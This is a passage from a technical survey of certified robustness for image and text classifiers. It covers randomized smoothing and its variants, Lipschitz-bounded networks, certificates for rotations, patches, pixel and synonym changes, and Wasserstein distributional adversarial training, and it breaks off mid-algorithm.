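For a deep network, pA has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 fresh ones to count how often f returns it. From this count they compute a lower bound on pA that holds with probability 1 − α, where α = 0.001. They set pB to one minus that bound, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(bound). If f returns the top class for 90,000 of the copies, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius in the example shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63.

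The failure probability α applies to each image separately, so on a test set of 10,000 images, up to ten certificates may be false on average.

With many classes, the shortcut for pB can give a much smaller certified radius than the full formula. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the full formula can give a positive radius even when pA is below one half. For instance, σ = 0.5, pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.2 give a radius of about 0.18, while the shortcut certifies nothing.

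Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on pA is only 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that this limits the radius to about 3.8σ, so a model with σ = 0.25 certifies nothing beyond a radius of 0.95. A million samples would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ. More noise increases the maximum radius, but it also hides more of the image and lowers accuracy at small radii. Papers usually report the best σ for each radius, so a single model may not reach all the figures in a row of their tables.

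Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 ImageNet images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because no class was clearly ahead. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

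### SmoothAdv

Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on images with added Gaussian noise. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) added adversarial training in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Their method, SmoothAdv, trains against attacks on the smoothed classifier. They found that this gave noticeably better certificates than ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier.

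Write F(x)_y for the probability that the network assigns to the correct class y. SmoothAdv searches the l2 ball around x for the point x′ with the largest value of

> −log( average over noise of F(x′ + noise)_y )

An earlier attack had put the logarithm inside the average:

> average over noise of −log F(x′ + noise)_y

The order can change which point an attack selects. Suppose that at one candidate point the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on nine noisy copies and one in a million on the tenth. At another point it gives 0.4 on all ten. The earlier attack selects the first point because the average loss is higher there, 1.48 against 0.92, mostly due to the tenth copy. SmoothAdv selects the second point because the smoothed probability of the correct class is lower there, 0.4 against 0.81.

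For each training image, SmoothAdv draws one to eight noise samples and uses the same samples to estimate the gradient at each of up to ten attack steps. It then adds the same noise to the attacked image and trains the base classifier on the resulting noisy images. After training, the certificate comes from Cohen's theorem, which holds regardless of how the base classifier was trained.

At an l2 radius of 0.5, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet. It sometimes slightly lowered standard accuracy. A federated version, Fed-SmoothAdv, trains the smoothed classifier across many clients.

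These certificates also cover small changes to every pixel. On CIFAR-10, an l2 ball of radius 0.435 contains the l-infinity ball of radius 2/255, since √3,072 × 2/255 ≈ 0.435. Through this conversion, the best model of Salman and colleagues certifies 68.2% of test images at 2/255, with a standard accuracy of 86.2%. Both figures are higher than those of AD-CERT, which was designed for the l-infinity norm and certifies 65.08%. The comparison somewhat favours smoothing, because its certificates are probabilistic and the model was the best of a large collection, some of which were trained with extra data. The conversion gives weak results at 8/255, which requires an l2 radius of 1.74, because the models of Salman and colleagues certify only about 25% of images at that radius, compared with SortNet's 40.39% at 8/255.

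### Attacks on smoothed models

Attacks on certified models mainly help measure how much robustness the certificates miss. Cohen and colleagues ran a PGD-style attack on a smoothed ImageNet model, searching beyond each image's certified radius. The attack found adversarial examples for some images but not others. Where it found none, either the certified radius understated the model's robustness or the attack was too weak.

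Salman and colleagues got a tighter estimate on CIFAR-10 by attacking Cohen's models with 20 steps of SmoothAdv, varying the number of noise samples used to compute each gradient. With one sample, the attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base classifier. As the number rose, accuracy under attack fell towards certified accuracy, and the attack's improvement levelled off at about 128 samples. A test with too few samples would have made the models look more robust than they are.

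The same experiment shows, apart from a small chance of sampling error, that SmoothAdv improved true robustness and not just the certificates. The certified accuracy of the SmoothAdv models was higher than the accuracy of Cohen's models under attack.

An attacker can still move the input to a point just inside the certified radius where A has a probability barely above one half. The sampled classifier then abstains most of the time, although g itself still returns A. An attacker can also search outside the ball for an input on which a wrong answer gets a large certificate.

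### Denoising with diffusion models

Most classifiers perform badly on very noisy images. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes noise from each noisy copy before classifying it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model for this step in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). Diffusion models are already trained to remove noise, because that is how they generate images.

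A diffusion model learns from images of the form √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise, where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises. The method therefore has to match the two descriptions of noise:

1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the step t at which (1 − a)/a = σ², and multiply the noisy image by √a.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
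4. Classify the estimate with an ordinary classifier.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, count the answers and apply Cohen's theorem.

The theorem allows any base classifier, so the denoiser and the classifier together can serve as one. Image generators usually remove noise over hundreds of steps, but here a single step gave higher accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first step already has all the available information about the image and later steps can only lose some of it.

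The table below compares the methods on CIFAR-10 by l2 radius. The extra-data row shows the best result at each radius from several ways of using more images.

| Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise training | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% |
| SmoothAdv with extra data | 81% | 63% | 52% | 40% |
| Diffusion denoising, fine-tuned classifier | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

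Carlini and colleagues list a lower figure, 74.9%, for SmoothAdv with extra data at a radius of 0.25, probably because they compare only noise levels of 0.25 and above, while Salman and colleagues also used 0.12.

The gain from diffusion is much larger on ImageNet. DRT, a 2021 method by Yang and colleagues, was among the strongest earlier methods at large radii.

| Certified accuracy, ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
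|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise training | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| DRT | 46.8% | 44.4% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion denoising | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

Part of this gain comes from classifiers pretrained on more data. The diffusion figures are also based on 1,000 test images, so each has a margin of error of up to about three percentage points. The advantage disappears at large radii because heavy noise destroys detail that no denoiser can recover.

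Later methods recovered some of the loss. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combined diffusion with classifiers trained for smoothing and added a second, local round of smoothing after the denoiser, reaching 53.0% at a radius of 1.5. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the denoising process to each input, with a new proof to cover the adaptation, and improved both certified and standard accuracy on ImageNet.

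### The problem with average certified radius

Many smoothing papers rank methods by average certified radius, which counts a misclassified image as zero. Sun and colleagues show that a useless classifier can outscore an accurate one on this measure. On a balanced two-class data set with σ = 1, a classifier that always answers "cat" gets the maximum radius of 3.8 on every cat, for an average of 1.9. A classifier that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image averages less than 1.3.

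The radius formula causes this. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to the radius as raising it from zero to 0.76, and any improvement below 0.5 adds nothing. Training methods that score well on average certified radius have followed this incentive, and Sun and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the leading methods all had lower pA on hard images than plain Gaussian training did. They then modified Gaussian training by discarding the hard training images and giving the easy ones more weight. With some further optimisation of the easy images, this set a new record for average certified radius on CIFAR-10.

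They recommend reporting the whole distribution of pA instead. For a fixed σ and number of samples, this distribution determines certified accuracy at every radius, and it would also show which images a method neglects.

### Networks with a bounded l2 Lipschitz constant

Smoothing also limits how fast a classifier's output can change, and Salman and colleagues used this limit to give a second proof of Cohen's theorem. After the transformation Φ⁻¹, each smoothed class probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The gap between two transformed probabilities therefore closes at a rate of at most 2/σ, and dividing the gap by this rate gives R.

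SortNet has a similar limit built in for the l-infinity norm. A network with one for the l2 norm also gives deterministic certificates without sampling. If the l2 Lipschitz constant of its vector of class scores is at most L, the certified radius is

> R = (top score − second score) / (√2 · L)

The factor √2 appears because an output change of length d can shrink the gap between the top two scores by at most √2·d, which happens when the top score falls by d/√2 and the second rises by d/√2.

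A large margin alone does not show that a network is robust. *Lipschitz Thinking* gives the example of a CIFAR-10 image that an ordinary network classified with a margin of 10.2, which an attack removed within a distance of about 0.07. For the same image, a network with L = 1 certified a radius of about 0.24 with a margin of only 0.34.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but usually a very loose one. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, yet the two together leave every input unchanged and have constant 1. Orthogonal matrices avoid this looseness because they preserve all lengths, so designers build networks from orthogonal or nearly orthogonal layers.

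*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters. Earlier networks either added a penalty for departing from orthogonality or used the slow method of computing an orthogonal matrix from free parameters at every step. LipNeXt updates each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, so it stays orthogonal up to small numerical errors, which the training program corrects once per pass through the data. To combine information from neighbouring pixels, LipNeXt shifts some channels of the image by one position. The paper proves that, with wrap-around edges, a single-channel convolution that preserves all distances must be a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

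On CIFAR-10, with generated images added to the training set, the largest LipNeXt model has a standard accuracy of 92.7%. It certifies 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 (0.14), 68.6% at 72/255 (0.28) and 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42). On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of two radii:

| ImageNet radius | Standard | Certified | Best earlier Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% |
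| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 14.2% |

The earlier network that reached 40.7% used generated training images, but LipNeXt did not. Larger models may do better. On a 400-class subset, making the network four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, although doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not help.

Smoothing still certifies far more ImageNet images than Lipschitz networks do. Even Cohen's 2019 model, which used no extra data, certifies 37% at radius 1. Diffusion denoising certifies 54.3% at that radius, but it needs 10,000 noisy copies of each image, while LipNeXt needs one pass. Lipschitz networks also can't simply reuse the best modern classifiers. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

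### Proxy certificates

Several groups have tried to keep the accuracy of smoothing without the sampling. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a network to predict the certified radius, but the prediction was too large on about a fifth of test images. *RRISE* adds a calibration step that turns such predictions into radii with a statistical guarantee.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, proposed ProxC, a simpler substitute for the full smoothing certificate. It adds noise to the input once, runs the classifier, and approves the prediction if its score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and choose the lowest value at which ProxC rarely approves an image that the full certificate rejects.

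False approvals must stay rare even under attack. Suppose the user accepts them on 5% of inputs. By the same bound as in Cohen's theorem, an attack of size r can raise a false-approval rate of q to at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ ). With σ = 0.5, the rate on unaltered images must therefore stay below 2.7% for r = 0.14 and below 0.4% for r = 0.5. For r = 0.75, the limit is 0.08%, which is too low to establish with 500 images, and the basic method approves nothing.

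On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the share of images that were both correct and approved compares with full smoothing as follows:

| Radius | Full smoothing | ProxC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.08% | 48.53% |
| 0.25 | 53.61% | 41.70% |
| 0.5 | 47.62% | 28.04% |
| 0.75 | 41.12% | none |

The proxy needs one pass through the network instead of 1,950. Choosing the label still takes 50 noisy copies, so the total falls from 2,000 passes to 51. A user can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve an image. At radius 0.14, this approves every image that full smoothing approves, but it takes 829 passes per image on average.

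In exchange, the user gives up the proof for each input. ProxC guarantees only that, on average over future inputs, at most 5% are approved after an attack changes their prediction. False approvals stayed below this limit when Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked the system with a method designed for smoothed models. But the rate may be higher for a particular class, or if the kind of images changes. The guarantee also assumes the attacker does not choose which images arrive. Someone who can submit any photograph could search for ones the proxy gets wrong and attack only those.

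## Guarantees for rotations, patches and word substitutions

Many ordinary alterations fall far outside any norm ball that current methods can certify. In *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020), an attacker who could change an image's brightness and contrast by up to 40% reduced the accuracy of an undefended ImageNet classifier from 74.4% to zero. Such an attack changes nearly every pixel value by a large amount, but the attacker chooses only two numbers. For a rotation, the attacker chooses only the angle. Certificates for these alterations limit the parameters, not the size of the pixel changes.

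A proof of robustness to rotation must cover every angle in the given range, because a network that passes tests on a grid of angles could still fail at an angle between two grid points.

### Smoothing over the angle

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, moved the noise of randomized smoothing from the pixels to the parameters. To classify an image, their system rotates it by many random angles and takes the most common answer. If the angles are spread evenly between −λ and λ, and the top two classes have probabilities pA and pB, the answer stays the same for every rotation θ with

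> |θ| ≤ λ · ( pA − pB )

A rotation by θ shifts the range of random angles by θ, replacing a fraction θ/(2λ) of the old angles with new ones. In the worst case, the classifier predicted the top class at every lost angle and predicts the runner-up at every new one. Then pA falls by θ/(2λ) and pB rises by the same amount, so they become equal when θ = λ(pA − pB). With λ = 18°, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certified angle is 14.4°.

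DeformRS adds Gaussian noise to the two parameters of a translation. The radius has the same formula as in ordinary smoothing, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), but measures how far the image moves. The formula also covers general affine changes, which have six parameters and include combinations of rotation, scaling, shearing and translation.

DeformRS can also let every pixel move independently, but the guarantee is then very weak. It certifies about 60% of CIFAR-10 images at a total displacement length of 2, whereas shifting an image by one pixel moves all 1,024 pixels, for a total length of √1,024 = 32. The guarantee therefore covers little beyond imperceptible distortions.

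DeformRS used a separate network for each kind of change. It certified 91.8% of CIFAR-10 images and 39% of ImageNet images against rotations of up to 10° in either direction. Against scaling, it certified 90.3% of CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to 20% and 42.8% of ImageNet images for changes of up to 15%. *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) later applied the same certificate to models trained across several clients.

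### The interpolation problem

The sliding argument assumes that two rotations in a row equal one rotation by the sum of the angles. That is true in geometry but not for stored images, because most rotated pixels land between grid positions and the program has to fill the grid by averaging neighbouring pixels.

For example, suppose one pixel in a row has value 1 and the rest are 0. Shifting the row right by half a pixel gives two neighbouring values of 0.5. Shifting it by another half pixel gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, whereas a single one-pixel shift would have kept the value 1 intact. The two results differ by about 0.61 in the l2 norm, although the total shift is one pixel in both cases.

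DeformRS avoids the problem through its threat model. The attacker controls only the angle, and the system adds its own random angle before transforming the original image once. Someone who submits an already rotated photograph falls outside this model, because the system must then rotate and average a second time. Alfarra and colleagues therefore warn that their figures are not directly comparable with those of TSS.

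TSS handles the finished image. For some alterations, two steps do combine exactly into one. Blurring an image twice, for example, equals blurring it once with the squared widths added together. Brightness changes and whole-pixel shifts also combine, so TSS can smooth over their parameters directly. For rotation and scaling it returns to pixel noise:

1. Rotate the image by N evenly spaced angles across the permitted range.
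2. Certify an l2 radius around each rotated copy with ordinary Gaussian smoothing, and let R be the smallest.
3. Prove that the image at every angle in between lies within R of one of the copies.

For the third step, the program measures distances on a much finer grid of angles, then adds the most that the distance could change between neighbouring grid points. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 copies and 200 finer steps in each gap. The finer steps take little time because they don't involve the classifier. Each copy requires running the classifier on up to 10,000 noisy samples, though the program stops sampling a copy as soon as its radius is clearly large enough.

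The table gives results on 500 test images per data set. "Under attack" means the accuracy that remained after two adaptive attacks.

| Data set and alteration | TSS certified | TSS under attack | Undefended under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 70.6% | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 63.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, rotation up to 30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
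| ImageNet, scaling up to 30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| ImageNet, shift up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| ImageNet, blur (squared width up to 36) | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| ImageNet, brightness and contrast up to 40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |

On ImageNet, the undefended network withstood scaling attacks better than the certified one and did about as well against rotation, so certified accuracy would have been a poor guide for choosing between them. A stronger attack could still lower the undefended network's accuracy, but these attacks had only one parameter to search and probably found most of the failures. The certified network may be less accurate because it has to classify images covered in pixel noise. TSS has a large advantage when it smooths over the transformation's parameters, as it does for blur and brightness.

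### Certified geometric training

Interval bounds can certify robustness to rotation without sampling. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) computes the lowest and highest value each pixel can take over a small range of angles, then passes these intervals through the network with IBP. Over a larger range, the intervals become too wide to prove anything, so the verifier divides the full range into tiny pieces and certifies each one.

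Training on every piece would take too long. For each batch, the program instead draws a random angle θ and trains on a narrow range around it:

> κ · loss( image rotated by θ ) + (1 − κ) · worst-case loss over θ ± ν

Over many batches, the random angles cover the whole range. The method is practical because the averaging weights depend only on the angle and the image size, so the program computes them once for all images. It also skips the weights that are zero, which typically make up more than 99% of them.

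The trained networks were certified as robust on 94.2% of MNIST images for rotations of up to 30° and on 63.2% of CIFAR-10 images for up to 10°. On TinyImageNet, the better of two architectures was certified on 17.4% of images for up to 5°. Yang and colleagues also trained a network to predict steering angles from road images. For rotations of up to 2°, the proven upper bound on the average worst-case error was 97.56° with ordinary training and 8.05° with certified training. Certified training also reduced the error on unaltered images from 6.07° to 5.36°.

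Super-DeepG, a newer verifier presented in *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), uses tighter bounds. It treats each pixel's value as a curve over the rotation angle and encloses the curve between two straight lines. It fits the lines to a few sampled angles, bounds how steeply the curve can change between samples, and shifts the lines outwards far enough to enclose the curve at every angle in the range. An older tool, DeepG, used the same idea but took about 2,390 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for rotations of up to 10°. Super-DeepG certified the same 65 of 100 images in 1.9 seconds each.

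The training method affects certification here for the same reason as with l-infinity bounds. On a network trained with intervals, the interval verifier certifies 63.2% of CIFAR-10 images and Super-DeepG certifies 63.1%, although the interval verifier needs to divide the 20° range into 100,000 pieces and Super-DeepG into 1,600. On the adversarially trained network, the interval verifier never certified more than 23%, however finely it divided the range.

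Rotating a flat picture only roughly models a moving camera. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) also covers changes of perspective, which are much harder to certify. It certified 69% of CIFAR-10 cases when the camera rolled by up to 5°, which amounts to a flat rotation, but only 10% when it pitched up or down by the same angle. It certified none on a set of traffic-sign photographs, but many of those runs reached the time limit, so this does not show that an attack exists for every sign.

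### Patches

An adversarial patch gives the attacker complete control over one region of the image. It is one of the few attacks in this literature that needs no access to the image file, because the attacker can print the patch and stick it on an object. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) neutralises the patch by covering it, without first locating it.

The defence needs a set of masks such that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it lies. Take a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and a patch of 32 by 32, about 2% of the area. With six mask positions along each side, the masks move in steps of 33 pixels and must be 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. That makes 36 masks, and the system proceeds as follows:

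1. Classify the image under each mask. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority, add every mask in turn as a second one, and classify again.
3. If all the answers for one of these first masks agree, return that answer.
4. If none of them passes, return the majority answer from the first round.

To certify a clean image of a dog, the verifier checks every choice of one or two masks, 666 in all. If the classifier answers "dog" every time, no patch of the assumed size can change the system's output. The proof follows the three ways in which the system can return an answer:

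- A wrong answer can't be unanimous in the first round, because one mask hides the patch and the classifier then answers "dog".
- A wrong answer can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores "dog".
- If the majority is wrong, the mask that hides the patch disagrees with it. Every second mask then also gives "dog", so the system returns "dog" before it reaches step 4.

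PatchCleanser's guarantee holds whatever the patch shows, even if the attacker knows the whole defence. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% standard accuracy and certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Earlier certified defences reached only about 55% standard accuracy, mostly because they relied on networks whose features each depend on a small part of the image. PatchCleanser works with any classifier that can still recognise an object when two blocks of the image are masked. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* therefore looks for better ways to train the classifier, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to images with several labels.

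The guarantee depends on the assumed patch size, and one extra pixel is enough to invalidate it. In the example, the first mask covers columns 0 to 63 and the next covers columns 33 to 96, so neither fully covers a 33-pixel-wide patch that starts at column 32. The proof no longer applies to such a patch, though the attack may still fail.

In a physical attack, the defender does not control how much of the image a patch covers. A sticker that fills 2% of the picture from four metres away fills about 8% from two. The attacker could also use two stickers. Xiang and colleagues can adapt the mask set to several patches or other shapes, but the computation grows quickly. If each mask consists of two blocks, the 36 masks become 666, and certification takes about 222,000 predictions per image, some with four blocks hidden.

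### A few pixels anywhere

A patch attacker in the ImageNet example can choose from 37,249 positions. In the l0 threat model, the attacker can change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image, each to any value. Even in a much smaller MNIST image, there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels.

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) verifies ordinary networks against such changes without masking the input. The verifier first computes a linear lower bound on the margin. Because the bound is linear, the worst choice of pixels is easy to find. The verifier calculates how much each pixel could reduce the margin and adds up the largest few reductions.

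When this bound is too loose, the program splits the pixel combinations into groups and checks each one. Suppose the attacker may change two of four pixels, the margin is 5, and pixels A, B, C and D can reduce it by 3, 2.5, 1 and 0.5. A and B together can reduce it by 5.5, so a single check of all six pairs fails. Pairs that include C can reduce it by at most 4, and pairs that include D by at most 3.5, so two more checks clear every pair except A and B. In a deep network, the linear bound also becomes tighter as the groups shrink. If the program still cannot prove robustness for one fixed set of pixels, it uses an exact solver.

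FocusBranch samples groups at the start to estimate which way of splitting will be fastest. At five pixels, it verified 641 of the 740 cases that known attacks had not ruled out, compared with 375 for the best earlier tool. On one convolutional MNIST network, it certified 67 of 100 images against any change to five pixels. The other 33 were already misclassified or had a known adversarial example, so the network's robust accuracy on these images is exactly 67%.

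The range is much wider for a fully connected network at six pixels, where 13 images are certified and another 46 remain undecided. Colour images are harder still. Deng and colleagues tested only ten CIFAR-10 images, at three pixels, and certified four.

### Word substitutions

For text, the usual perturbation set lets an attacker replace each word with any synonym from a fixed list. If 20 words have five options each, there are about 95 trillion versions of the sentence.

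A classifier that only adds up a score for each word can be certified without this enumeration. Suppose it calls a film review positive if the total is above zero. In "a good film with fine acting", let "good" score 2, "fine" score 1 and the other words zero. If the attacker may replace "good" with "decent" (1) and "fine" with "okay" (−0.5), the lowest possible total is 0.5, so the review is certified. This bound is exact because each word contributes separately.

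A deep network first turns each word into a vector. The verifier can draw a box around the vectors of all permitted substitutes and pass it through the network with IBP. The box also contains points that correspond to no word, which loosens the bound, so certified training again helps. Jia and colleagues trained text classifiers this way in 2019. On IMDB film reviews, these classifiers were 75% accurate under adversarially chosen substitutions, compared with 8% for classifiers trained in the ordinary way.

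Smoothing also works for text. The system replaces every word with a random entry from that word's list and takes a majority vote over the resulting predictions. If the lists are equally long and each of an attacker's substitutes shares 90% of its list with the original word, then after three substitutions the original and altered texts still share at least 0.9³ ≈ 73% of their random sentences. A top class with probability 0.9 therefore keeps a probability of at least 0.63.

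Both proofs cover only the listed word substitutions, with word order unchanged. They don't cover typing errors, inserted sentences or paraphrases, so these certificates are a poor fit for prompts to chat models. The list can also be wrong. If it treats "fine" and "mediocre" as synonyms, a classifier must ignore a real change in meaning to be certified.

### Several kinds of change at once

A certificate for one norm always gives some guarantee for the others, but often a weak one. An l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 contains the l2 ball of the same radius, so SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% also holds for l2 changes of length up to 0.03. LipNeXt, which was built for the l2 norm, has a certified accuracy of 81.7% for l2 changes of length up to 0.14.

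The conversion from l2 to l0 is more useful. Changing one CIFAR-10 pixel alters three colour values by at most 1 each, an l2 distance of at most √3 ≈ 1.73. The SmoothAdv models certify about 25% of test images at that distance, so they provably resist any one-pixel change to those images. Covering any change to three pixels would require a certified radius of 3.

Training for one norm can also lower robustness under another. For example, two linear classifiers with weights (1.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.8) can both give an input a score of 1. The first then has the larger l-infinity radius (0.83 against 0.63), but the second has the larger l2 radius (0.88 against 0.83). Training for both norms therefore requires a compromise, and an image counts as certified for both only if both proofs succeed. CURE (Jiang and Singh, 2024) trains a single network on bounds for the two norms together.

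TSS certified 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10°, and fewer when the guarantee also covered other changes. Allowing brightness to change by up to 10% as well reduced the share only to 70.2%, but adding an arbitrary l2 change of length 0.05 reduced it to 64.2%. Covering the l2 change matters in practice because a real photograph of a tilted object never matches the computed rotation exactly.

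### Perturbation classes compared

| Alteration | Method | Assumption that must hold | Realistic attack or fault it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast, blur, whole-pixel shifts | TSS, noise on the parameters | The change follows the stated formula | Poor lighting, bad focus, off-centre framing |
| Rotation or scaling of a finished image | TSS, pixel noise at sampled angles | Same averaging rule and padding as in the proof | Tilted or zoomed camera |
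| Rotation or deformation through a parameter | DeformRS | The system transforms the original image only once | Attack through the controls of a simulator |
| Rotation, scaling or shearing, without sampling | Certified geometric training, Super-DeepG | Same averaging rule and padding as in the proof | Tilted or zoomed camera |
| One region with any content | PatchCleanser | One patch, no larger than the defender assumed | Printed sticker |
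| A few pixels with any values | FocusBranch | No more than the stated number of pixels change | Edited image file, faulty sensor pixels |
| Synonyms | Interval bounds or random substitution | Every substitute is on the list and word order is fixed | Rewording a message to pass a filter |

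## Adversarial training over a Wasserstein ball of distributions

The certificates discussed so far each cover a single input. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) instead bounds the average loss when an attacker can change the whole data distribution. Its method is a form of adversarial training that comes with a proof for smooth networks and small attacks.

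### The ball and the attacker's budget

The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the data distribution P₀ contains every distribution P that the attacker can reach from P₀ at an average transport cost of at most ρ. The cost of moving one unit of probability from z₀ to z is c(z, z₀), which in most of this work is the squared Euclidean distance between the two inputs. The cost is infinite if the labels differ, so the attacker can alter only the input.

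With squared distance and ρ = 0.01, the attacker can either move every point by 0.1 or move 1% of the points by 1. Certificates for an l2 radius of 0.1 cover the first attack but not the second.

An attacker can do much more damage when the limit applies to the average over images rather than to each image. Suppose an attacker has to move four images by 0.05, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.3 to make a classifier get them wrong. With a limit of 0.1 per image, only the first attack succeeds, so the error rate is 25%. If the limit is instead an average squared distance of 0.01, the squared distances can add up to 0.04, and moving the first three images uses only 0.031. The remaining 0.009 is enough to move about a tenth of the fourth image's probability, which brings the error rate to about 77%.

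Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) ran attacks of this kind on real classifiers in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*. They searched for misclassified points near each test image, then solved a linear program to decide how much probability to move to each point. The table shows the lowest accuracy any of their attacks reached on one network per data set, with the change to each image measured in the l-infinity norm.

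| Data set and ε | Unaltered | Every change at most ε | Average squared change at most ε² | Average change at most ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

A guarantee over a Wasserstein ball is therefore much stronger than a per-input guarantee of the same nominal size, and much harder to give.

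### Replacing the budget with a price

Searching over all distributions in the ball is impractical, so Sinha and colleagues replace the budget with a price γ for each unit of cost. The "robust surrogate" is the highest loss an attacker can reach from z₀, minus the price of getting there:

> φγ(z₀) = max over z of [ loss(z) − γ · c(z, z₀) ]

A duality theorem connects the two problems:

> max over P in the ball of E_P[ loss ] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P₀[ φγ ] }

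One direction of this equation is easy to prove. By the definition of φγ, the loss at any destination z is at most φγ(z₀) + γ · c(z, z₀). The average of the second term over any attack within the budget is at most γρ, so every choice of γ gives a valid upper bound, which is enough for a certificate. Proving that the best γ makes the bound exact is harder.

For example, suppose the loss rises with slope 3 along a line. If the penalty for moving a point is γ times the squared distance, the attacker moves every point by 3/(2γ) and gains 9/(4γ) after subtracting the penalty. With ρ = 0.01, the bound on the increase in average loss is 0.01γ + 9/(4γ), which reaches its minimum of 0.3 at γ = 15. The attacker achieves exactly this increase by moving every point by 0.1.

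### Why the price has to be high

The surrogate needs only a separate maximization for each data point, but for a neural network this is still the difficult inner problem of adversarial training. If gradient ascent stops at a local maximum below the global one, it underestimates φγ, and the computed upper bound may be false.

A large enough γ removes the other peaks. Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most L in any direction, while the term −γ · (distance)² curves downwards at a rate of 2γ. If γ is greater than L/2, their sum curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak, which gradient ascent will find.

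However, a large penalty γ also keeps the attack small. At the point that maximizes the penalized loss, the gradient of the loss equals 2γ times the distance moved. The proof requires 2γ to be greater than L, so the attacker moves a point by less than the gradient divided by L. For the loss 1 − cos(3x), L is 9 and the gradient never exceeds 3, so the proof covers only attacks that move points by less than 1/3.

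The smoothness condition excludes ReLU networks, because the gradient of a ReLU jumps at zero. Sinha and colleagues instead use exponential linear units (ELUs), which replace the corner with a smooth curve. Even with ELUs, L is hard to compute for a deep network. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a γ large enough to guarantee a single peak keeps the attacked points so close to the originals that the method approaches ordinary training.

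### The algorithm and its certificate

Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a training example with input x₀.
2. Starting from x₀, run gradient ascent on the loss minus the price. The experiments used 15 steps.
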